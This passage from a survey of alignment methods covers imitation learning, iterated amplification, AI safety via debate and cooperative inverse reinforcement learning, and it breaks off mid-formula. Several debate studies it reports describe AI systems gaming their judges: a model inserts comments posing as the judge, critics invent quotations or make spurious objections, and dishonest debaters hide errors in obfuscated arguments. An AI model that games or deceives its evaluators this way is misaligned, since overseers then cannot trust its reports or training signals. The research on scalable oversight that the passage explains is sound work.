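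Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar pattern in what models forget. They trained models on new tasks, such as answering chemistry questions and using software tools. Among models that learned the new task equally well, those trained with SFT lost more of their earlier abilities than those trained with reinforcement learning. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the new model's answers and the original model's on the new task. In a small test with images of digits, SFT on examples chosen to minimise this divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

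Both studies suggest that models learn best from demonstrations close to what they would produce themselves. This is a problem for imitating people, whose answers may be good but very unlike the model's. It also means that Hou and colleagues' results do not show that human demonstrations can replace reinforcement learning, since most of their best data came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

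Chu et al., Hou et al. and Shenfeld et al. also used automatic checks of success for reinforcement learning, so their results provide little evidence about tasks where the reward has to come from human judgement.

Developers can also use both methods in turn. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some other methods appeared to beat supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning only because of bugs in the training software. Once researchers fixed the bugs, the simple sequence did best.

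### The safety case for imitation

Behavioral cloning does not optimize a policy against a reward model, so it does not train the policy to exploit the model's errors. A cloned policy also tends to do roughly what a person would do, which makes it easier to predict. The KL penalty gives RLHF some of the same protection by keeping the policy close to a starting model that learned by imitation.

However, this protection lasts only while the copy is accurate. When a kart driven by a cloned policy drifts to the edge of the track, it no longer drives like the expert it was trained to copy, even though nobody gave it a bad reward. Even an accurate copy is unsafe if the person copied is careless or dishonest.

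The other main objection is that imitation is limited to roughly human performance. A copy may be faster and cheaper than a person and combine the skills of many people, but it has no direct way to find a better solution than any it has seen. Carroll calls this limit "both a blessing and a curse". He cites the argument that developers will have an economic incentive to abandon imitation for less safe methods that outperform people.

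Developers can also start with imitation and then optimise further, but the protection weakens as they do. Sun and van der Schaar give the example of AlphaGo, which first learned from the games of human experts and then reached superhuman play through reinforcement learning. They note that people struggle to understand the new strategies that reinforcement learning produces. Early training on human behaviour therefore does not guarantee that a system's later behaviour will be human-like.

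### Iterated amplification

*Iterated amplification* tries to get past human ability without giving up imitation. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose that the assistant should imitate a person who has help from several copies of the assistant itself. They write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the system made up of a human *H* and copies of an assistant *X*. Training repeats these steps:

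1. The human breaks a question into easier ones.
2. Copies of *X* answer the easier questions.
3. The human combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. *X* trains to give that final answer directly.

At first *X* answers at random, so it learns to answer only the questions the human can answer alone. Once it can answer those, the human can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and *X* then learns to answer those too. To save the human's time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and this model produces most of the training data.

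One of the paper's five test tasks resembles shuffling a pack of 64 cards the same way many times. To find where a card will be after 16 shuffles, the system works out where it will be after 8, and then where a card in that position will be after 8 more. Once *X* has learned to answer directly for 16 shuffles, the system can use it to answer for 32.

In *X*, amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up a question. But a simple program supplied these demonstrations in place of a human, so the experiments do not show whether people can break down real problems this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

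Christiano and colleagues give comparing two designs for a city's transport system as an example of a real problem. The human might ask copies of *X* about costs, risks and which neighbourhoods each design would serve, then decide how much each matters. Her values shape how she combines the answers, so nobody has to write them down as a reward function. Christiano and colleagues contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, which could handle such a problem only with a model of what people would want if they could think much better than they do.

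The method assumes that a person working with several copies of *X* does at least slightly better than one copy alone. It also needs *X* to be accurate, because errors can compound from one level of difficulty to the next. Suppose *X* is right 99% of the time, and each harder question needs two of its answers. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the harder answers will be right about 98% of the time. Six levels up, answers will be right only about 53% of the time, even if *X* copies every answer perfectly.

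Harmful behaviour could spread in the same way, and Carroll doubts that each round would reliably preserve what the human wants. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the human and her assistants also inspect the model during training. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications would use the amplified system to learn a reward function and then train *X* to maximise it. This would bring back the risk of reward hacking, which imitation avoids.

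## What does debate assume about its judge?

In debate, a person chooses between two arguments about work that the person could neither do nor check alone. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, in which a person decides how to break up a hard question. In debate, one AI system defends an answer, and its opponent looks for the flaw in that defence.

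### A debate about a holiday

Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins and the other loses. Irving and colleagues propose training by *self-play*, in which a system debates a copy of itself and learns to do more of whatever wins.

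In one example of debate, someone asks where to go on holiday. The first debater answers Alaska and the second answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind. A judge who stopped earlier might have chosen Bali without thinking of the passport, or Alaska without knowing about the express service.

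The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer weather. A debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because it has conceded that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. If both sides choose their best replies, one short exchange is evidence about all the arguments they could have had. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end.

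Both debaters may give the same answer, or argue that the question is too hard to answer with confidence, so neither has to defend a false answer. After training, developers can use the system's answers without running any debates.

People won't have time to judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts, as in learning from human feedback. They expect this judge model to need less data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. But the judge model would still be a learned reward, with errors that the debaters could exploit.

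### How a dispute narrows to one step

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a weak judge can settle a large question. In a small version, a debater claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and its two numbers must add up to 26. There are 15 primes below 50 and 10 from 50 to 99, so at least one of its numbers has to be wrong. If it says 15 and 11, the opponent challenges its count for the upper half.

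The debater now has to divide its 11 primes between 50–74 and 75–99, and the opponent again challenges the half with the false count. After a few more rounds, they disagree only about 91, which the debater claims is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13. The judge has only had to add up the counts and check one number. About 40 halvings would be enough to settle a dispute over the number of primes up to a trillion.

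The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need. Irving and colleagues replace the human with a *polynomial-time* judge, meaning a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge working alone can answer the questions in the class P. If someone hands it a proposed solution to check, it can settle those in NP, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. With a debate, the first debater deserves to win if

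$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here *q* is the question, *H* is the judge, and the *x*'s are the statements. In words, the first debater can make an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, it can make another, and so on until the judge accepts its case. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

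The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. To know which half of the range to challenge, the opponent has to know how many primes each half contains, which is the problem the judge wanted help with. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

### What the judge and the debaters must be able to do

Debate assumes that its judge can correctly assess the last step of a debate, even without understanding almost anything else in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, which the judge can check by its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues admit that this will leave readers uneasy, because nobody knows how well people can make such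 checks.

They also worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the correct rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Better instructions, practice or a vote among several judges might help.

The judge must also accept that refuting one point is enough to win, even when the losing debater made another, more moving point. This rule suits a proof better than a case built from many weak clues, where no single clue has to be right. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each clue, so that an opponent can attack a clue only if the stated confidence is too high. The dispute also has to end in something the judge can see, so two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever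 reveals the coin.

The debaters have to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using the same network for both mostly solves this, although the side that speaks first or last may still have an advantage. Training could also cycle, with both debaters becoming honest and losing their practice at exposing lies, until one starts lying again and wins for a while.

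Most importantly, debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question and say the assumption may hold in some settings and fail in others.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail when a debater makes an *obfuscated argument*, which contains an error that neither debater can find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, credit Barnes (2020) with identifying the problem and report that it arose naturally in her experiments.

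One example is a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but the opponent has to say which, and it can't do so without factoring the number. If it guesses, it will probably choose a range that contains no factor and lose.

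In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Their protocols also cover systems that involve chance, which the original halving method did not. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large piece of software, they would have to write documentation that answers every possible objection in advance, so the debate loses its ability to narrow the dispute to one small part.

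The 2025 protocol keeps the zooming but changes the opponent's job. A *prover* breaks its claim into subclaims. An *estimator* gives the probability that each is true, without having to say where the error is. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a person judges the last one, and the prover receives

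$$c\,(z - \hat p)$$

where *z* is 1 if the person finds the subclaim true and 0 otherwise, $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability, and *c* is +1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The estimator receives the opposite amount. Earlier rounds have smaller rewards of the same kind, which the prover earns by showing that the estimator's probabilities in one round don't fit those in the next.

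Suppose the prover divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the big number, into ten ranges. The fast test shows the estimator that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which one, so the estimator gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%. If the prover picks a range at random and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so the obfuscation no longer helps the prover.

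The estimator's new freedom also lets it doubt a correct argument a little at every step, which creates a different problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. An honest prover then wins against any estimator if it has a stable argument and can answer the subclaims. Some estimator can always keep the average payoff low against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol rejects a true claim that has only unstable arguments, which makes the system less useful but doesn't reward a lie.

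An earlier version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the current authors found and corrected. The bound on the estimator's computation is still large because it contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The rewards that separate honest from dishonest provers can also be tiny. With ρ at 4 and three levels of subclaims, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/256.

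### Arguments that survive small errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Suppose a debater claims that most of the 90 papers on some question support a certain view, because 60 of them do. If the majority claim is false, at least 15 of those 60 don't support the view. The opponent can pick one of the 60 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding one of these, without knowing in advance which they are.

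If the debater instead claims that exactly 50 of 99 papers support the view, a single bad paper overturns the majority. A random check would find it only once in 50 tries. Under the new rules, the opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is this sensitive. Li and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy human judgements.

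They measure sensitivity by *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the study of how many questions a program must ask. It equals ρ, so it is 4 for the 60 papers and 50 for the 50. The calculation also tells the opponent how often to check each subclaim. If the original answer is wrong, this strategy passes the error down to the next level with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Over *d* levels, the chance of catching it is at least

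$$\rho^{-d}$$

With ρ at 4 and three levels, a single debate has a one in 64 chance of catching a false answer. About 300 independent debates would catch it 99% of the time. If each claim splits into 90 subclaims at each of the three levels, a full check would cover 729,000 final claims.

The older protocol guaranteed honesty only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depended on the prover's. The new one guarantees it for every question, and each side's honest strategy works whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

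They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, which it can query but not look inside. Any such protocol needs a number of human judgements that grows in proportion to $\rho^d$. If every step of a proof must hold and each round splits the proof in half, ρ is 2 and $2^d$ is the total number of steps, so debate saves nothing over checking them all. The obfuscation problem therefore has a solution for arguments that don't depend on every piece of evidence, but arguments in which every step is essential will need a different approach.

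### Learning what the judge accepts

In all these proofs, the debaters already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask whether debaters could learn this. In their model, the debaters know only a set of rules that the judge might follow. In each round, one debater proposes a yes-or-no answer, they debate it, and they see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the proposer gives over time.

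Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can't learn if each tries to win, but can learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments to learn about the judge's rule from the verdict, which a debater that only wants to win has no reason to do. So competition isn't always the best way to learn from a judge, though the result doesn't show how common such problems are.

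Lechner and colleagues also examine a judge who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. They describe problems that a learner can learn with *d* mistakes when the judge is always right, but where *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows with *d* × *k*. If *d* is 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause mistakes on the order of 200. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the long-run error rate can approach the rate of wrong labels, but under debate it may never get that low.

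### When a critic helps a judge

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and an image classifier acted as the judge. One program named the correct digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and chose the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time when the six pixels came from a debate. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start.

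Later experiments used language models, with mixed results. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had no consistent advantage over the judge answering directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage shrinks once the judge can see the text too. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence, which is easier than helping a judge reason.

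Elasky and colleagues tested debates with no hidden information on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the proposer, which is called *consultancy*. The score in the table gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

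| Debater and judge | Problems each solved alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
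| Logic: Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |

A debater's criticism did not always help, even when the debater was more skilful than its judge. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more problems than its judge, but its criticism made no difference. Criticism from Qwen3.5-122B, which was only about 9 points ahead of its judge, helped a great deal, although a simpler prompt halved the gain.

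The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling them apart. Judges checked solutions much less often after a critic had spoken, and tended to cite its opinion as evidence. Elasky and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

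Where debate helped, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it. Adding a round of rebuttals after the critic's opening statement had no measurable benefit.

### Debate as a replacement for RLAIF

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on a judge's verdicts, using maths problems similar to those in a US school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model solved slightly fewer problems than the judge at first, but soon solved more.

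In the RLAIF version, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the share of votes in favour was the reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution and earned the share of votes the solution lost. A third version rewarded correct final answers directly. The highest accuracy on problems outside the training set was as follows:

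| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

At peak accuracy, debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on true answers, though the gain was only two percentage points. The difference was larger after the peak, because accuracy fell with further training under RLAIF but stayed close to its peak under debate. RLAIF's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell, which is the same overoptimisation that Stiennon and Gao found with reward models. Developers without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so comparing the two peaks makes RLAIF look better than it would be in practice.

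Kenton and colleagues also found that the judge's verdicts moved steadily further from the truth under RLAIF but stayed close to it much longer under debate. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

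One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of problems. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes, so they did limited harm.

These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, and the judge, which favoured length, sided with it on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces *judge hacking*, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors, unless designers restrict the players.

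They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to its level in debate with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests, at least when the judge is weak.

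Another test bears on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers, and it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Convincing the judge of the truth was much harder, and the critic improved only slowly when they rewarded it for doing so.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less encouraging results. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues restricted their starting model's reasoning because it could already solve most of its maths problems. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Both studies indicate that a critic will exploit a weak judge if it can.

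Both studies used maths, where a critic can point to a definite mistake. Kenton and colleagues warn that on tasks without a checkable answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

### How people judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that collected 507 judgements from people. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Each person chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

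Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. People in a separate group could question a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer that might be true or false. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

These groups were much smaller than one might expect from the total of 507. The percentages are consistent with correct answers rising from 38 to 53 among 92 people who read a debate, and falling from 41 to 39 among 80 who had an adviser. If so, the main result is a net gain of 15 correct answers. The debate group also started about ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. On final answers alone, debate is ahead by about nine points, but with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The experiment is good evidence that people learned something from the debates, but weaker evidence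 that debate is better than an adviser.

Accuracy on related questions that the debate had not covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant, so it doesn't support Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit also carried over to those questions.

AI judges gained little from the same kind of debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and most other settings showed no comparable gain. These two judges already had far more knowledge than the human judges, so debate could add less. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4's decline is a warning for developers who plan to replace human judges with AI models to save money.

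### Errors that judges share

A judge who makes random mistakes is a smaller problem than one who makes the same mistake every time. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, but voting won't correct for a blind spot that all five share. A debater trained to win will tend to find that blind spot and steer debates towards it.

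Voudouris and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, show in theory that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win. They propose juries of diverse judges as a possible remedy, since people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same errors.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges. For human judges, a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. For AI judges, no method of combining verdicts significantly improved accuracy, even with larger panels. When similar judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

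## How do the methods act on the same small problem?

So far, each method has come with its own example, which makes the methods hard to compare. The CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contains a game small enough to solve by hand, and every method can be applied to some version of it.

A person needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. The assistant initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. She goes first and makes two clips, two staples or one of each. The assistant sees what she made and then makes 90 clips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

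A clip and a staple together are worth 1, so 50 of each are worth 50 whatever she prefers. Ninety clips are worth 90θ, which could be anywhere from 0 to 90.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the game only to compare IRL with CIRL. They give the human's best policy but no average rewards. The averages below are new calculations from their numbers, and the versions of the game for the other methods are also new. In these versions, nobody is mistaken about her own preferences.

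### Copying her or inferring her goal

An expert who ignores the assistant makes two of whichever kind she values more. The larger of θ and 1 − θ averages 0.75, so her two items are worth 1.5 on average.

A literal imitator makes the same two items as the human. (The original game doesn't give the assistant this option, so this version adds it.) The pair earns 3 on average, and the assistant uses little of its capacity. It would do far better if it had learned to make as many as possible of whatever the human made, but a demonstration of two paperclips doesn't show that it should copy the kind of item rather than the number.

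An IRL assistant that sees two clips infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. By that estimate, 90 clips are worth 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 staples are worth 22.5, so it makes 90 clips. The pair ends up with 92 of the kind she prefers, worth 92 × 0.75 = 69 on average.

The assistant never makes the mixed batch, because an expert makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. As a result, the pair does worse than it could when she hardly cares which kind she gets.

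### One of each as a signal

Suppose θ is 0.49. She slightly prefers staples, so as an expert she makes two, and the IRL assistant adds 90. The 92 staples are worth 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the assistant concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. Her own two items are worth 1 instead of 1.02, but the total rises by about 4.

As Hadfield-Menell puts it in his thesis, she is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 clips. Staples and the mixture are equally good when

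$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

Clips and the mixture are equally good when 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, the other threshold is θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. Her best policy is to make one of each when θ is between these two values and two of her preferred kind otherwise.

The assistant has no reason to change its replies once she does this. After one of each, its average estimate of θ is 0.5, so 90 of either kind would be worth only 45. After two clips, its average estimate rises to about 0.78, which makes 90 clips an even better choice than before. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other and form the CIRL equilibrium.

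The signal matters only when θ falls between 41/92 and 51/92, which happens about 11% of the time. The gain over IRL is 5 at θ = 0.5 and shrinks steadily to zero at both ends of the interval, so it averages 2.5 within it. Over all values of θ, the gain is

$$\tfrac{10}{92} \times 2.5 = \tfrac{25}{92} \approx 0.27$$

The average total rises from 69 to about 69.27, entirely because the human changes her behavior. The assistant responds to each signal exactly as the plain IRL assistant would, so she can teach it even though it isn't designed to account for teaching.

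The example proves that expert demonstration can be suboptimal, but it was never meant to show the size of the gain from a better strategy, which depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose the assistant could make 70 of each instead of 50. An IRL assistant that saw two clips would still value 90 clips at 67.5, so it would make the mixed batch whatever she did. The pair would earn 71.5 on average. A pair that used "two clips" to mean a strong preference and "one of each" to mean anything weaker would earn about 75.8.

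In this version, the human can't improve the outcome alone. The assistant ignores her signals, so she may as well make what she likes, and as long as she does that, the assistant is right to ignore her. Each is playing a best response to the other. Hadfield-Menell proves that this can happen with a variant of Lavaland, the grid world from the inverse reward design experiments. The human has several equally good training paths, and she is as likely to want lava as to want to avoid it. If she picks a path at random, the assistant learns nothing about lava, and neither player gains by changing policy alone. Both would do better if one path meant "lava is good" and another meant "avoid it".

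### Asking instead of signalling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that no pair can do better than one whose assistant already knows the goal. In the office-supplies game, such an assistant makes 50 of each whenever θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, since 90 of her preferred kind would then be worth less than 50. She makes two of the kind she prefers and doesn't have to signal anything. The average total is

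$$69 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 5 = 69 + \tfrac{5}{18} \approx 69.28$$

CIRL falls short of this by about 0.006. Part of the shortfall is the value she gives up by making one of each. The rest comes from values of θ just above 4/9 or just below 5/9, where she prefers the mixed batch, but by less than she would lose by signaling for it.

Learning from comparisons closes the gap if asking questions doesn't reduce the pair's reward. The assistant asks whether she prefers 90 clips or 50 of each, then whether she prefers 90 staples or 50 of each. If she chooses the mixed batch both times, θ is between 4/9 and 5/9. Otherwise, her answers show which item she wants 90 of. Either way, the assistant makes the best batch, and the pair earns 69.28.

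The questions have to be about the assistant's options. Asking her to compare two clips with one of each reveals only whether θ is above 0.5, because two clips are worth 2θ and one of each is worth 1. Comparisons between her own possible batches can reveal only which kind she prefers, so the assistant would do no better than with IRL. A developer who collects comparisons on small, cheap cases and applies the result to large ones has the same problem.

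The answers are also less useful if the options change later. If she chooses 90 clips over 50 of each, the assistant knows only that θ is above 5/9. Suppose it can now make 60 of each. She would prefer that if θ is below 2/3, but the assistant's average θ is 7/9, so it values 90 clips at 70 and makes them.

A CIRL game can include questions as moves, and CIRL then also reaches 69.28, with only one question. The two items she makes already show which kind she prefers, with no loss, so after two clips the assistant only has to ask whether she wants 90 more or 50 of each. CIRL did worse than comparisons in the original game entirely because the rules let her communicate only by making things.

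Asking every time is worthwhile only if the burden of asking is very small. A question adds up to 0.28 if the expert never signals, but only 0.006 if she already signals by making one of each.

### A reward written before the third option existed

For inverse reward design, suppose the assistant can make only 90 clips or 90 staples when she writes its reward function. She prefers clips, so she writes a reward that counts only clips, and the assistant makes 90 clips, as she wants. Someone then upgrades the machine so that it can also make 50 of each.

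Her reward is evidence only that θ is above 0.5. An assistant that plans with the average θ in that range and one that takes her reward literally both make 90 clips, a batch worth 67.5 on average.

An assistant that plans for the worst case compares the lowest value each batch could have. Ninety clips could be worth as little as 45, while the mixed batch of 50 of each is always worth 50, so the assistant always makes the mixed batch. This raises the lowest possible value by 5 but gives up 17.5 on average. The mixed batch is better only if θ is below 5/9, which happens in one case in nine.

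Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their IRD assistant check a sample of candidate rewards instead of all of them, which can change this result. With 10 samples, there is a 31% chance that every sampled θ is above 5/9, in which case the assistant makes clips. With 50 samples, the chance is about 0.3%.

The choice of zero point matters even more. The calculation above measures each batch against making nothing. If the assistant instead measures it against the 90 clips it made in training, those clips score 0 under every candidate, while the mixed batch could score as low as −40, at θ = 1. Under the same worst-case rule, the assistant now always picks the 90 clips. So being "cautious" can mean choosing either the batch with a guaranteed value or the batch the designer has already seen, which are different batches here.

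Active inverse reward design would not help here, because its questions would cover only the choice between clips and staples.

### Clips that don't work

In all these versions, she can judge any batch perfectly once she sees it, so she could pick the one she wants and debate would add nothing. For a case where debate could help, let θ be 0.6 and suppose that 20 of the 90 clips would be defective, which she can't tell by looking at the pile. The mixed batch has no defects.

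The 90 clips appear to be worth 90 × 0.6 = 54, so she would choose them over the mixed batch, which is worth 50. Their true value is 70 × 0.6 = 42.

In a debate, one AI system argues for the clips and the other for the mixed batch. The second system wins if it can show her enough defective clips. The clips would still be worth 50.4 with six defects but 49.8 with seven, so the second system has to point out seven, and she has to check only those. If she picked clips at random, she would have to inspect about 30 on average to find seven defective ones.

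This works because the opponent knows which clips are defective and she can recognise a defect when she sees one. If the clips fail only after a month of use, she cannot check the claim, and a debater could just as easily invent defects in a sound batch.

The defects change her decision only if θ is between 5/9 and 5/7. Below that range she wouldn't have chosen clips anyway, and above it even 70 good clips are worth more than 50. Exposing the defects raises the average value of the assistant's batch over all values of θ from 60.9 to 61.7.

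The methods that learn her preferences all fail at θ = 0.6 if she doesn't know about the defects, even if the assistant does. She makes two clips, or says she prefers 90 clips to 50 of each. The assistant's average estimate of θ is then between 0.75 and 0.78, depending on the method, so it values the 70 good clips at 52.5 to 54.4 and makes them, but they are worth only 42 to her. The assistant needs to tell her about the defects and ask again. A CIRL assistant has a reason to do this if the game allows it, because it shares her reward. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to tell her because doing so can help it win.

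### The results

The table gives the value of the assistant's batch alone and with the human's two items added. The figures are averages over θ, except in the last two rows, where θ is 0.6.

| Method | Assistant's batch | Both batches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal imitation | 1.5 | 3 |
| IRL from expert demonstrations | 67.5 | 69 |
| CIRL equilibrium | 67.78 | 69.27 |
| Two free comparisons | 67.78 | 69.28 |
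| CIRL with a free question | 67.78 | 69.28 |
| IRD, planning with the average | 67.5 | 69 |
| IRD, worst case measured from zero items | 50 | 51.5 |
| Hidden defects, judge alone | 42 | 43.2 |
| Hidden defects, with debate | 50 | 51.2 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the methods, because the versions of the game differ. The late upgrade and the hidden defects are each there to test one method, and other choices would have made either method look better or worse.

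The game also leaves out most of what makes the real problem hard. Her goal is a single number, whereas the building tasks in *AssistanceZero* have about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Nor does the game show how hard it is to find a good pair of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count the policy pairs in games of this form. With *N* possible preferences, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, there are

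$$M_H^{\,N} \cdot M_A^{\,M_H}$$

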